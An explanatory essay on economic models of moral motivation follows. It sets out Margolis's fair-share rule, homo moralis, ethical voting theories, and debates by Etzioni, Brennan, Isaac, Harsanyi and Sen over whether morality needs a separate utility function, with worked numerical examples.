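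Homo moralis differs more clearly from warm glow. Fosgerau and Weibull consider goods that damage the environment, in a large population that shares the damage. If a product does $50 of damage, a shopper with a κ of 0.2 buys it only if it is worth at least $10 more to her than its price. If the price includes a $50 tax and she knows the government returns the revenue to consumers, she no longer needs the extra $10, because the revenue offsets the damage. A shopper who gets a warm glow from refusing the product would still have the same reason to refuse it.

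### Groups of two and groups of five

*Dilemma of Dilemmas* (Shank, Kashima and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that bears on several of these models. The experiment examined why larger groups sometimes cooperate more than small ones and sometimes less. One reason is that an experimenter who adds players has to choose which part of the game to hold constant. If the multiplier stays the same, each contributor gets back a smaller fraction of what she gives, so keeping that fraction constant requires a higher multiplier.

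Shank and colleagues recruited 390 Americans online and put them in 99 groups of two or five. Each person received 100 points in each of 31 rounds and chose whether to keep or contribute them. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the payoffs before playing. The first three columns of the table below describe the six versions of the game, and the last two follow from them by arithmetic. The fourth column is G′/S′ in the fair-share model if G counts only other people's points.

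| Players | Multiplier | Points the contributor gets back per point given | Points others gain per point the contributor loses | κ above which a homo moralis contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 1.9 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 16 | 0.06 |

With the multiplier held constant, people in groups of five cooperated less than people in pairs. With the contributor's own return held constant, people in groups of five cooperated more than pairs when that return was 0.60 and about as much when it was 0.80. The table fits this pattern fairly well, because contributing is a worse bargain in the larger group when the multiplier is constant and a better one when the return is constant. Cooperation may not have changed at 0.80 because most people who would contribute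 at a ratio of 16 would already do so at 4, but this explanation was made after seeing the result.

Shank and colleagues then simulated players who put weights on their own outcome, other people's outcomes and equality. The simulation reproduced the results only when it included both the individual preference and the group preferences. This is good evidence against pure selfishness, since a selfish player would keep her points in all six games. It is much weaker evidence for a second utility function, because the simulation matched the data using a weighted sum, which amounts to one function, and did not include a weight that rises with past giving.

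The concern for equality gives a player a reason to match what the others do. If the other four players in a group of five have contributed, the fifth can make everyone's outcome equal by contributing too, and if none of them has, she can do so by keeping her points. The fair-share player has no such reason, because in these games a contribution does the same good whatever the others do. In the Swiss result, however, information about other people had little effect, so it is hard to say how much matching matters.

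Long games with all-or-nothing choices could test Margolis's first rule more directly. Suppose a player in the two-person game with a ratio of 4 has a W of 1 plus 5 times the share of points she has given so far. W reaches 4 when she has given 60 percent, so she should contribute about three rounds out of five and become less likely to contribute after a run of gifts. An altruist or a homo moralis with a fixed weight should make the same choice every round. A player who makes random errors might also contribute three rounds out of five, but her recent gifts would not affect her next choice. The experimenter would need to give the player a new partner every round, so that she had no reason to reward or punish anyone.

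### Do voters make mistakes, or do they care?

Margolis discussed random errors in his 2008 article on turnout, a reply to Levine and Palfrey's *The Paradox of Voter Participation* (2007). Levine and Palfrey tested a standard model of costly voting in the laboratory, and their data matched its three main predictions, including that turnout would fall in larger electorates and rise in closer elections.

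Their account of turnout in large elections uses quantal response equilibrium (QRE). In a Nash equilibrium, the usual solution to a game, everybody makes the best choice given what the others do. In QRE people make mistakes, but they make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones, and everyone's choices reflect the fact that others make mistakes too. A common version gives the chance that a person votes as

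1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λ(pB − c))),

where pB − c is the net gain from voting and λ measures how sensitive people are to money. If λ is 0, everyone tosses a coin. If it is very large, nobody makes mistakes.

In a large election pB is close to zero, so voting is a mistake for a selfish person with any cost. With λ at 1 per dollar, someone whose trip costs 20 cents still votes 45 percent of the time. This falls to 27 percent at a cost of $1 and to under 1 percent at $5. So QRE can produce substantial turnout without any public spirit if many people find voting nearly free.

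Margolis argued that QRE could produce the same effects as NSNX in the situations where those effects would be expected. Both should bring predictions closer to the data than Nash equilibrium does, so a good fit for one is not much evidence against the other. He proposed telling the two models apart by varying the parameters of an experiment. It is unclear whether anyone has run such an experiment.

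The two models predict different results for some variations on the experiment. An experimenter could raise what the election is worth to other players while leaving the voter's own payoffs unchanged. A selfish QRE voter would behave as before, while an NSNX voter would vote more often. Or the experimenter could multiply everybody's payoffs and costs by ten. The QRE voter should then make fewer mistakes, but the NSNX voter should hardly change, because G′ and S′ have risen together.

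If a defender of QRE added a concern for others to the voter's utility, the first variation would no longer distinguish the models. It would be better to ask half the players to make an unrelated gift beforehand. The gift should reduce voting in the fair-share model but have no effect on a QRE voter with a fixed concern for others.

### One function that explains turnout

Edlin and colleagues place Margolis's model among the "dual-utility" theories that resemble their own, but their model needs only a voter who puts a fixed weight on other people's benefit. They also predict how she votes. Suppose the weight is a tenth, the better option is worth $10 to each person affected, and the voter has a private stake of $10,000 in the other. In a company with four shareholders, her concern for the others is worth about $4, so she votes for her own interest. In a country of 300 million people, it is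 worth $300 million, so she votes for what she thinks is the common good. She votes as Margolis's bifurcated man might, although her weight on others' benefit stays the same.

The formula also predicts fairly steady turnout, because the feedback from low turnout is now strong enough to bring voters back. Calculated turnout stays between 20 and 80 percent even when one election is a hundred times as important as another.

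A rising weight would add little to this in most cases. In their earlier example, a vote was worth $250 to other people, so if the trip costs $5, the ratio of group benefit to private cost is 50. A weight of a tenth corresponds to a W of 10, so a year of volunteering would have to raise W fivefold before the voter stayed at home. If the trip cost $20, the ratio would be 12.5, and a small rise in W would be enough to keep the voter at home. Researchers looking for the fair-share effect in elections should therefore study people who only just find voting worthwhile.

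Economists disagree about whether altruism can sustain turnout in very large electorates. *Altruism and Voting* presents a model in which it can, however many voters there are, but Alger and Laslier find that altruists would make no effort to vote. The difference comes largely from how they model a large electorate. Alger and Laslier assume an infinite population, in which one vote has exactly no effect, so an altruist has nothing to value in voting. The cancelling that Edlin and colleagues rely on requires a finite electorate. In an infinite one, the fair-share voter would stay at home too, because G′ would be zero.

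Homo moralis still votes under that assumption, because she considers what would happen if a share κ of the population acted as she does. In one of Alger and Laslier's examples, supporters of the two parties vote with probabilities of about 22 and 14 percent when κ is only 0.1, and 61 and 54 percent when κ is 1.

Feddersen and Sandroni (2002), in *A Theory of Participation in Elections*, also assume that no single vote matters. Their ethical voters work out which rule would be best if people who share their preference followed it, taking the other side's behaviour as given, and get a payoff from doing their part. The rule is to vote if one's cost of voting is below a certain cut-off.

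Suppose 7,000 citizens prefer one candidate and 3,000 the other, with costs of voting spread evenly from $0 to $10, and the cut-off is $3 for the larger group and $6 for the smaller. The larger group then casts 2,100 votes and the smaller one 1,800. These numbers are invented, but they match two of the model's predictions: the minority turns out at a higher rate, and the majority's candidate is still more likely to win. A majority supporter with a cost of $4 gets the payoff for doing her part by staying at home. In the fair-share model, by contrast, abstaining saves private costs but earns no moral credit.

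The two theories of ethical voting make different predictions about turnout among a minority party's supporters. In Alger and Laslier's model, if people choose how hard to try to vote before they know which party they will prefer, supporters of a party that is likely to be in a clear minority may not vote at all. If they choose afterwards, supporters of both parties make some effort. Data on minority turnout could therefore help to choose between the two theories, but would be little help in telling whether people keep count of what they have given.

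In the 2026 model by Bernhardt and colleagues, citizens want to join fellow supporters at the polls, but they also have two other motives. A citizen gets more out of voting when her side's votes together do more to change the chance of winning, and when she cares more about who wins. Bernhardt and colleagues report that, with all three motives, the model matches the main facts about turnout in direction and size, using earlier studies and their own data. This is promising, but they built the model to reconcile those facts, so it still needs to predict new ones.

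The fair-share model has rough counterparts to two of the three motives in the 2026 model, the concern with changing the result and the concern with who wins, since G′ is larger when a vote does more good or the result matters more. It has no counterpart to the third, the wish to join in. When more of a voter's allies vote, W does not change, and G′ rises only if their votes make hers more useful. If voters do want to join in for its own sake, Margolis's two rules leave out part of what moves them. None of the 2026 model's three motives, however, depends on how much a citizen has already given.

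## Is morality a separate utility, or an extra term in one function?

Several models with a single utility function fit the evidence on giving and voting about as well as Margolis's model with two. Amitai Etzioni argued for a second utility because he thought that duty and pleasure are different kinds of value, and that economists who merge them misunderstand why people act. His case doesn't depend on the second utility improving predictions. His critics replied that a utility function only has to reproduce people's choices, and that one function can do that whatever people's reasons are.

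### Pleasure and duty

Etzioni (1986), in *The Case for a Multiple-Utility Conception*, argued that people pursue at least two irreducible sources of value, pleasure and morality. Irreducible here means that neither is a form of the other and that they are not both forms of some third thing. He thought the obvious worry was unfounded, namely that accepting two utilities might lead to a third and a fourth, and that theorists might then restore order by looking for a common denominator, which would bring back the single utility. He put most of his effort into distinguishing the sense of having met a moral obligation from all other satisfactions.

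He developed the argument in his book *The moral dimension* (1988). Rowen and Dietrich (2004), in *Incorporating Ethics into Economics*, describe three meanings of "utility" that he found in economics. Pleasure-utility is happiness, as in Jeremy Bentham's work. Interdependent-utility adds the pleasure a person takes in other people's pleasure. X-utility is a number that represents a ranking, whatever the reasons behind it. "Utility function" is used in this last sense here.

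Etzioni thought that the first meaning leaves out morality and that the second is too broad. If people can get satisfaction from anything, every possible act maximises satisfaction and the theory rules nothing out. The third meaning avoids both problems by not specifying what is being ranked, so a ranking of what someone likes to eat looks the same as a ranking of what she thinks is right.

Etzioni thought all three miss what he called affirmation. Satisfaction comes from doing what one enjoys, while affirmation comes from living up to a commitment and need not be pleasant. One of the examples is religious fasting. A woman may be hungry and irritable all day and still be glad that she kept the fast. On this view, her act is moral because she did it out of a belief that it was right. Etzioni held to the distinction for decades, and a section of his 2018 book, *Happiness is the Wrong Metric*,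 is headed "Affirming Behavior Is Painful, Not Pleasurable". That is too strong as a general rule, since plenty of people enjoy helping their neighbours. A more defensible claim is that they would still have a reason to help if they didn't enjoy it.

Etzioni traced moral commitments to the community and called his approach the "I & We paradigm". The "I" has its own interests, and the "We" is the community whose values the person shares. A community can appeal to values its members already hold and encourage them to take up new ones. For example, Etzioni says an appeal to stop littering won't work until people care about the environment. Once they do, the value is their own and the community no longer has to press them.

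The "We" is broader than Margolis's G. Fasting, or keeping a promise to a friend who has died, may do the group no good, but both could be duties in Etzioni's sense. Beckert (2008), in *The road not taken*, looked back at Etzioni's book after twenty years and agreed that people take their community's norms and interests into account. He suspected that sociologists had neglected the book partly because it mixed an account of how people act in the economy with one of how society should organise it. This mixture also makes the debate about two utilities harder to follow, because some arguments concern what people do and others what would be admirable.

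### Lost wallets and blood donors

Etzioni supported his case with everyday observations and with research, including studies of kidney donors, volunteers for bone marrow donation, and how guilt affects people's willingness to comply with a request. Lost wallets and blood donation are similar cases.

*Ethics And Economic* describes an experiment in which researchers dropped wallets around New York, each with some cash and the owner's name inside. Finders returned almost half of them with nothing missing, although doing so took trouble and money. Pure selfishness doesn't explain this well, and the essay argues that sympathy doesn't either, since people usually feel less sympathy for strangers.

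Suppose someone finds a wallet holding $50. If she returns it, she loses $50 and the owner gains $50, plus the convenience of having his cards back. To return it out of sympathy alone, she would have to care about a stranger's money nearly as much as her own. Someone who cared that much would regularly send cash to strangers, and hardly anybody does. More plausibly, she returns it because she thinks the money is his and she has no right to keep it. The fair-share model also has trouble explaining the return, because moving $50 from one person to another adds little to the good of the group.

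Santa Clara University's *Giving Blood* describes Ernie Lightman's survey of nearly 2,000 voluntary blood donors. At first, they tended to give because of a general wish to help and outside prompts, such as a convenient clinic or an appeal. Over time, they increasingly described their motives in moral terms, including a sense of duty. This looks like Etzioni's process of making a value one's own, since the act stayed the same while the reason changed. But people may also use moral language to describe what has become a habit. And if the less dutiful donors dropped out early, those who remained would sound more dutiful as a group even if nobody had changed.

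If the change was real, it also conflicts with Margolis's first rule, which says that past giving should make a person less willing to give again. Both cases are evidence that people have moral motives that are not just a taste for pleasure. But they don't help determine how many utility functions a theorist needs, because a single function can include a term for keeping what isn't one's own or for doing one's duty at the clinic.

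### A balance without a formula

Isaac (1997), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, quotes Etzioni's claim that people try to balance duty against pleasure and do not maximise either. Musialik and Musialik (2019), in *Multiple Utility Concepts*, find that Etzioni illustrates this balancing with examples but never describes how it works. They add that morality in those examples only limits the pursuit of satisfaction, so it is hard to call it a second goal.

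Suppose a colleague asks a nurse to cover a shift on her free Saturday. If all we know is that she balances duty against pleasure, either answer would fit. Etzioni adds that people are less likely to honour a moral commitment when it means giving up a lot. That makes the theory more useful, because it predicts that she will refuse more readily if she has an expensive trip planned. But it also implies a rate of exchange. If she would give up a $60 concert ticket to cover the shift but not a $200 weekend away, her sense of duty on this occasion is worth between $60 and $200 to her. She may find it distasteful to put it that way, but Isaac's point is that an observer can work out such a value from her choices.

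*Introduction for Kantian Ethics and Economics* mentions that Lanse Minkler put commitment into a simple mathematical model of choice.

### The case for a single function

The best-known attack on multiple utilities is the economist Timothy Brennan's *A Methodological Assessment of Multiple Utility Frameworks* (1989). It starts from completeness, the assumption that a person can compare all the actions open to her. Brennan suggests calling this the "single utility assumption". Without it, he says, it is hard to understand what choosing would mean. Economists also need it when they claim that a policy makes someone better off. If a reform raises a woman's S and lowers her G, two separate utilities do not determine whether she has gained or lost overall.

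Rowen and Dietrich report two more of his objections. The first is that keeping moral and selfish preferences separate leaves out the trade-offs between them. A person who could profit by acting badly also expects to feel bad about it, and she weighs the profit against that feeling. This is a fair objection to Etzioni, but not to Margolis, whose rule for W is a rule for making such trade-offs.

The other objection is that neither careful thought nor social agreement is enough to give one preference priority over another. People can plan a murder carefully. A whole society can be racist, and a victim's self-interested wish for equality should not have to give way to that shared preference. These examples show that the second utility is not automatically better. They don't affect a purely descriptive model, in which G is whatever the person takes to be good for the group, because a racist's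 G can explain how he votes even if it is appalling.

*The Utility of Multiple Utility* (Lutz 1993), a comment on Brennan, defended multiple utility. Brennan replied the same year in *The Futility of Multiple Utility*. They disagreed about whether a second utility is any use to the theorist. Lutz's references include Charles Taylor's "The Diversity of Goods" and a collection of research called *The Hidden Costs of Reward*. The collection raises the possibility that paying people for something they already wanted to do makes them less willing to do it, which would be a difference in behaviour.

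Suppose a woman values giving blood unpaid at 30 points, as a moral act, and values the hour it takes at 20. She gives. A clinic then offers her a payment worth 15 points. If she feels that the money turns her gift into a sale, she loses the 30 points, and 15 is not enough for the hour, so she refuses. She would accept 25, but as a seller. A function that simply adds the payment to the other values would not predict the refusal, but a single function can produce all three choices if it counts the 30 points only when the gift is unpaid. The example is evidence against treating morality as a fixed bonus, which an economist who thought of duty as just another taste might well have missed. But the example doesn't require a second function.

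Isaac generalised the objection by arguing that any interesting theory of choice has to explain what people do when their motives conflict. If it does, and people resolve these conflicts consistently, then the theory has already made the motives comparable in the only sense that a utility function requires. He called this "formal commensurability", meaning that an observer could describe people's choices afterwards as if they had calculated in common units, whether or not they did. A defender of two utilities must therefore either leave the balance between them vague, which gives no predictions, or specify it, which lets an opponent rewrite the theory with one function.

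Isaac notes that even strong advocates of multiple utilities sometimes allow that it may be formally possible to rewrite them as one function, and he cites Etzioni's own book. He also quotes the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson, who thought this was possible but found it more enlightening to keep the utilities separate. Isaac asks them to explain why it is more enlightening.

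### Rewriting the fair-share rule

The fair-share model does specify the balance, so it can serve as a test. In the earlier example, Smith has 100 to divide, each unit he gives adds 0.02 to G, and S is the logarithm of what he keeps. Suppose he has already given a share h of his income in response to some earlier appeal. If he now gives g, his weight on self-interest is 1 + 10h + 0.1g, and he stops where

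0.02 × (100 − g) = 1 + 10h + 0.1g.

Solving for g gives (1 − 10h) ÷ 0.12. That is 8.3 if he has given nothing before, 4.2 if he has given 5 percent, and 0 if he has given 10 percent or more.

Jones has one utility function and no inner agents. He chooses g to maximise

0.12g + (11 + 10h) × ln(100 − g),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each unit he gives raises the first term by 0.12 and lowers the second by (11 + 10h) ÷ (100 − g). He stops where the two are equal, which is where

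0.12 × (100 − g) = 11 + 10h.

Solving this also gives (1 − 10h) ÷ 0.12. Jones gives exactly what Smith gives, whatever the value of h.

For each further unit, Smith compares 0.02 with W × S′, and the difference is his net reason to give it. Adding up these differences from the first unit to the last produces Jones's function, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice, so the two men agree about every unit as well as about where to stop. The same method works for any rule that gives a definite answer about the next unit, provided there is only one amount to choose. If Smith had to choose several amounts at once, such as money for one cause and hours for another, his answers would also have to be consistent with one another.

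An observer who recorded Smith's gifts at every value of h could not tell him from Jones, so these choices do not require two utilities. The objection succeeds here against Margolis's claim that the duality was irreducible.

Jones's function isn't necessarily a good guide to what motivates Smith. Only 0.02 of the 0.12 comes from the good that each unit does, though all of it looks as if it does. The other 0.10 comes from the rising weight. The distinction matters as soon as the situation changes. The table below gives the single function that matches Smith in four cases.

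| Situation | Function that matches Smith | Gift |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.12g + 11 × ln(100 − g) | 8.3 |
| He has already given 5% of his income | 0.12g + 11.5 × ln(100 − g) | 4.2 |
| Each unit does twice as much good | 0.14g + 11 × ln(100 − g) | 21.4 |
| His income is 200 | 0.07g + 11 × ln(200 − g) | 42.9 |

An economist who mistook the 0.12 for the value of the good done would double it to 0.24 after a flood and predict a gift of 54.2 instead of 21.4. The rich man has the same S, G and rule for W as everyone else in the table, but his W rises more slowly with each unit because a unit is a smaller share of his income. Someone who fitted a function to his gifts alone would find a coefficient of 0.07 and might wrongly conclude that he cares less about giving. One general function covers all four rows, but it is easiest to find by starting from Margolis's two rules.

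The same goes for h. Economists usually define utility over what a person has or gives now, which gives them no reason to ask what he gave last winter. An economist who saw his gifts fall in June could add the term afterwards, but Margolis had a reason to expect past giving to matter before seeing the fall. This argument is about how people come up with good models. Isaac could accept all of it, because he allows for functions whose value depends on the surroundings as well as on the option. He adds that such functions won't help if nobody can observe the relevant surroundings, or if the surroundings include the list of available options. The first condition could be a problem for h, since it is easy to record a man's donations but hard to know whether he counts the evenings he spends looking after his mother as giving.

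The single function also doesn't measure how well Smith's life is going. When he gives 8.3, S falls by 0.087, while the single function rises by 0.043. The two scales aren't comparable, but the changes have opposite signs. Brennan wanted a single ranking partly so that economists could tell when someone is better off. Jones's function ranks the options in the order Smith would choose them, but we can't tell from it whether he gave because it made him better off or because he was willing to be worse off.

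### Does a single function make everyone selfish?

Rowen and Dietrich argue that a single utility function cannot represent someone who does the right thing only because it is right, since anyone who maximises utility must be getting utility from the act. An adult who risks drowning to save an unknown child may be acting this way. A parent who saves her own daughter acts partly for what she gains from the child's survival, so a single function can represent her.

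Isaac disagrees, relying on an argument by the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler that a desire can be mine without being a desire for my own benefit. For example, I can want a stranger's child to live for the child's sake. Isaac also quotes the philosopher David Schmidtz, who points out that we could not get a mental reward from helping people unless we already cared about them.

If a utility function is only a score for options, Isaac is right. The rescuer's score for jumping in is higher than her score for staying on the bank, whatever her reason for jumping. Rowen and Dietrich reach their conclusion because they take utility to measure well-being as well as to represent preferences. They still favour a single function, because it handles trade-offs better.

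But defining utility so thinly brings back Etzioni's complaint that the theory can't be wrong. Isaac accepts much of this. He says maximisation predicts nothing until the theorist adds specific claims about what people want. His example is leaving a tip in a restaurant one will never visit again. A theorist could explain it by a "taste for tipping", which explains nothing else. A taste for fair exchange would also explain why people return favours and resent being cheated, so it could be proved wrong in more ways. Theorists can avoid empty explanations by using a few motives to explain many kinds of behaviour. The number of utility functions doesn't matter here, because a careless theorist can invent a new utility for tipping as easily as a new taste.

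### Feeling torn, and feeling guilty

The feeling of conflict in moral choices is a psychological fact that neither framework explains. Defenders of two utilities often point out that moral choices hurt, and Etzioni's later book has a chapter called "Bring Back the Moral Wrestler". But a theorist has to add the struggle separately in both cases, because Jones only finds the highest point on a curve and Smith's rule only compares two numbers. Isaac notes that people can also be torn between two selfish options, such as a relaxing holiday and an exciting one.

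Etzioni also thought, as Isaac mentions in a note, that a clash between moral and other values may leave a person less able to pursue either. The nurse who agrees to cover the shift but resents it may work badly and get no rest. Researchers could test this claim about behaviour by comparing people who do the same job with and without a competing commitment. If it is true, both a single function and two functions with a simple weight would need an extra term for the harm done by the conflict itself.

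Some people go out of their way to avoid a moral choice. Suppose a man gives $10 when a collector rings his doorbell, but would pay $3 to be out when she calls. A single utility function can explain this if it includes the discomfort of refusing. If refusing her to her face feels as bad as losing $12, he would rather give $10 than refuse, and would rather pay $3 to be out than do either. A function that covers only where his money goes can't explain his behaviour, because he could keep the $3 by staying at home and refusing.

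Guilt after the choice is similar. If a man keeps his money, feels guilty and does nothing further, his choices don't reveal the guilt. If the guilt makes him more generous next time, it affects his behaviour, and the rewritten fair-share function could include it by counting the refusal as a negative h. With h at −0.05, his next gift would be 12.5 instead of 8.3. The guilt studies that Etzioni cites are therefore relevant to which terms a good model should contain (Margolis's two rules have none for a past refusal), but they do not settle whether those terms belong in one function or two.

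### Duties that come first

A person might also refuse to trade duty against comfort at all. Under strict priority, she first picks the options that best satisfy her duty and considers her own interest only when choosing among those. No numerical utility function can represent some rankings of this kind, so in those cases morality can't be an extra term in one.

A person who always puts duty first can have a complete and consistent ranking that no single utility function can represent. Suppose a woman can do any amount of her duty between 0 and 1, and can have a hot or a cold dinner. She always prefers more duty done, however small the difference, and uses her preference for hot dinners only to break ties. If a utility function scored her options, the hot dinner would have to score higher than the cold one at each level of duty, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different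 levels couldn't overlap, because a cold dinner with slightly more duty done must beat a hot one with slightly less. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such utility function exists.

This argument refutes the claim that every consistent chooser has a utility function, but it is much weaker as a claim about behaviour, since real options come in steps. If duty comes in whole minutes and comfort in whole points from 0 to 99, a score of 100 × minutes + comfort gives exactly her ranking. We can only ever observe a finite number of her choices, and this kind of score can fit any finite set of them.

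If a duty has strict priority, its price doesn't affect whether a person fulfils it. A worker who treats his union subscription as a strict duty pays whether it costs $5 or $50, while one who weighs duty against comfort stops if the price gets high enough. An observer can look for the price at which he stops, but failing to find it shows only that any such price is above the highest one tried. By this test, Etzioni's own remark about costs counts against strict priority for most people most of the time. A strict duty with no limit is also hard to live with, because a person who put the smallest benefit to others above all her own comfort would soon have no comfort left. Strict priority is believable only for duties that a person can finish, such as paying the subscription. Isaac doubts that it matters much in practice.

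Isaac takes rules more seriously. He calls behaviour "strongly rule-governed" when people follow a rule without considering features of the situation that would justify an exception. A shopkeeper may price everything at cost plus a third even when another price would earn more, and a man may keep a promise after it has stopped being useful to anybody. If such rules always give consistent answers, one function can still describe the results, although it will misdescribe how the person decides. But Etzioni argued that moral rules are not consistent with each other, and that people tend to settle clashes between them on non-rational grounds. Isaac agrees that this is an empirical question. If Etzioni is right, some moral behaviour has no utility function, and a separate function for morality wouldn't help because the moral rules themselves would conflict.

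### Values with no common scale

Incommensurability, the claim that two values cannot be measured on one scale, can mean several things. One is that duty doesn't feel like a quantity of pleasure, a psychological claim that is probably true. Another is that no salary would make up for abandoning one's father, which is an ethical claim. Isaac's formal commensurability is consistent with both, because a fitted function describes what people choose without showing that the choice made up for what they lost.

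Being unable to rank two options can also lead to different behaviour from thinking them equal. Suppose a woman has to choose between a job abroad and staying near her elderly father, and cannot rank the two. The employer then adds $500 to the salary. If she had thought the options exactly equal, the extra money would decide the matter, but she may still be undecided. A utility function can't represent this, because it must score one option higher or both the same, and any improvement would break a tie.

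Brennan could say that whatever she finally chooses shows her ranking, but one choice shows only what she did that time. To find the difference in behaviour, we would have to see her face similar choices repeatedly, and perhaps turn down the better-paid job after accepting the worse-paid one on another occasion. Even then, a person who has a utility function but sometimes makes mistakes might do the same. So incommensurability is still a claim about behaviour, but ordinary choices are poor evidence for it.

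Philosophers disagree about whether people are irrational if they have no consistent way to reconcile morality with self-interest. Broome, in *Deontology and Economics*, agrees with Etzioni that people often act from moral motives, but expects this to change economics less than Etzioni believed. Isaac quotes him as holding that people who do not consistently reconcile morality with self-interest are not acting on any rational principles. Isaac thinks this is too harsh, because someone could have a consistent ethical theory and know exactly how to pursue her own interest, but still have no principle for deciding between the two.

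Musialik and Musialik think the philosopher Gregory Kavka found a way to explain such choices without a common scale. In a 1991 paper, he treated a person as a group of subagents, each responsible for one value, and the person's choice as the outcome of a game between them. Each subagent needs only its own ranking of the outcomes. One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma inside a single person.

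In an invented case, a man's selfish side decides how he spends his evenings, and his public-spirited side decides how much committee work he takes on at weekends. Both draw on the same energy. Each side would rather do more than less, whatever the other does, so he goes out every night, sits on four committees, and does both badly. Both sides would prefer that both held back, and they would agree to do so if the only alternative were overdoing both. But when he can choose any combination, he overdoes both.

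No single ranking of the outcomes fits both choices, because one requires overdoing it to rank above holding back and the other requires it to rank below. Isaac's claim that every interesting theory of choice makes the motives comparable is therefore too strong, since this theory predicts what the man will do in each situation without comparing his values. Isaac's narrower claim still holds, because it concerns conflicts that people resolve consistently, and this man does not. But the prediction depends on the rules of the game, such as which side controls the evenings, and a theorist who can choose those rules freely has as much freedom as one who can choose W.

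## What if a person ranks whole preference orderings instead of weighing two utilities?

A person with conflicting values can also judge her own preference rankings instead of weighing the values on a common scale. A driver, for example, may think it would be better if she preferred the bus. In the 1970s Amartya Sen proposed that moral judgments often take this form. He was partly responding to the economist John Harsanyi, who had already modeled each person as having two rankings.

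### Harsanyi's two rankings

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, separated a person's subjective preferences from her ethical ones. Her subjective preferences are the ones she actually has and acts on. They are broader than S because they may include love for her children or loyalty to a club. Her ethical preferences are the ones she would have if she judged each option as though she had an equal chance of being anyone it affects. Harsanyi argues, in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, that if she is rational about risk, she then ranks the options by everyone's average utility.

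Suppose a council wants to build a cycle path along a street with ten residents. Anna would lose her parking space, which would lower her utility by 6 units, and each of her nine neighbours would gain 2 units. Subjectively, she opposes the path. If she had an equal chance of being any of the ten residents, she would expect to gain (9 × 2 − 6) ÷ 10, or 1.2 units, so ethically she supports it.

The council then asks the residents to vote. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post, relays Sen's complaint that Harsanyi's two orderings give no basis for choosing when they conflict. A fixed weight would decide Anna's vote, since she would support the path if she gave her neighbours' gains more than a third of the weight she gave her own. Harsanyi supplied no such weight, and arguably didn't need one. He wanted ethical preferences to define a society's welfare, and he defined subjective preferences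 as the ones that determine what people do. On that definition, Anna's ethical ranking affects her vote only if it has already changed her subjective ranking.

Two rankings may also be too few. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, points out that the claims of families, friends, local communities and social classes lie between the claims of oneself and the claims of all. Anna could rank the options by what suits her family, or her side of the street, and get a different ranking each time.

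### Sympathy and commitment

*Rational Fools* attacks the habit of defining preference by choice, which turns even a fanatical altruist into a maximiser of her own utility. Sen recalls an English literature exam in Calcutta that asked him to compare Hermia and Helena from *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and say which he would choose. He thought economists were making a similar mistake, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one.

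He therefore distinguished two ways of caring about other people. As Rowen and Dietrich summarise it, a person acts from sympathy when concern for others directly affects her own welfare. She acts from commitment when a situation doesn't affect her welfare but she is prepared to act because she thinks it is wrong. An example from Anderson's *Beyond Homo Economicus* (2000) fits commitment well. Someone can repay a lender she hates because she feels a duty to. Her motive can't be sympathy, since she would enjoy seeing the lender go without.

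Extended utility can easily include sympathy as one more thing that affects a person's welfare. Commitment is harder to include, because a committed person may knowingly choose the option that is worse for her. A single ranking can't then correctly describe both her choices and her welfare. *Rational Fools* proposes replacing it with a structure that includes meta-rankings, or rankings of whole preference orderings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* quotes the statement, "We need to consider rankings of preference rankings to express our moral judgments".

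### Three orderings for one dilemma

Sen had developed the idea using the prisoner's dilemma in "Choice, Orderings and Morality" (1974). Macintosh (1991) restates and criticises the example in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two prisoners each choose whether to cooperate with the other or defect, and more points mean less time in jail. The first number in each cell is your score and the second is your partner's.

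| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever your partner does, you get one more point by defecting. If you both defect for this reason, you each get 2 points, but you would each have got 3 if you had both cooperated.

Sen compared three ways of ranking the four outcomes that are possible when you and a partner each cooperate (C) or defect (D). Your own action is listed first, so DC means that you defect and your partner cooperates.

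| Ordering | From best to worst | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | DC, CC, DD, CD | Defect |
| Assurance | CC, DC, DD, CD | Cooperate if your partner will, otherwise defect |
| Other-regarding | CC, CD, DC, DD | Cooperate |

The assurance ordering differs from the selfish one only at the top. Someone who has it would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit him, but she still doesn't want to be exploited. Someone with the other-regarding ordering would rather be exploited than exploit the other person.

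Sen suggests that a moral person would have one of the two unselfish orderings, which places both above the selfish one. The order of those two is less clear. The other-regarding ordering is more generous and doesn't depend on trust, but it is also very self-denying. Harsanyi's impartial judge would score CC at 3, CD and DC at 2.5 each, and DD at 2, so she would be indifferent about which prisoner gets exploited. Ranking CD above DC requires caring more about your partner's points than your own. A meta-ranking can leave these two orderings unranked.

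Now suppose two people still have selfish preferences, but both act as if they had assurance preferences, and each trusts the other to do the same. Both cooperate and get 3 points instead of 2, which on their selfish ordering is their second-best outcome rather than their third-best. Sen concluded that people should bring each other up to have moral preferences, or at least to act as if they did.

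A person with the assurance ordering cooperates only if they have enough trust in their partner. Score the ordering 4, 3, 2, 1 from best to worst, and let p be the chance that your partner cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 1 + 3p and defecting 2 + p, so you cooperate only if p is above one half. If being the only cooperator were a disaster, scored at −5 instead of 1, p would have to be above seven eighths. Andrew Schotter's experiments, which Anderson reviews, fit this reasoning. People's willingness to make a costly effort for a group depended on whether the group had cooperated before and on how much they would lose if the others held back.

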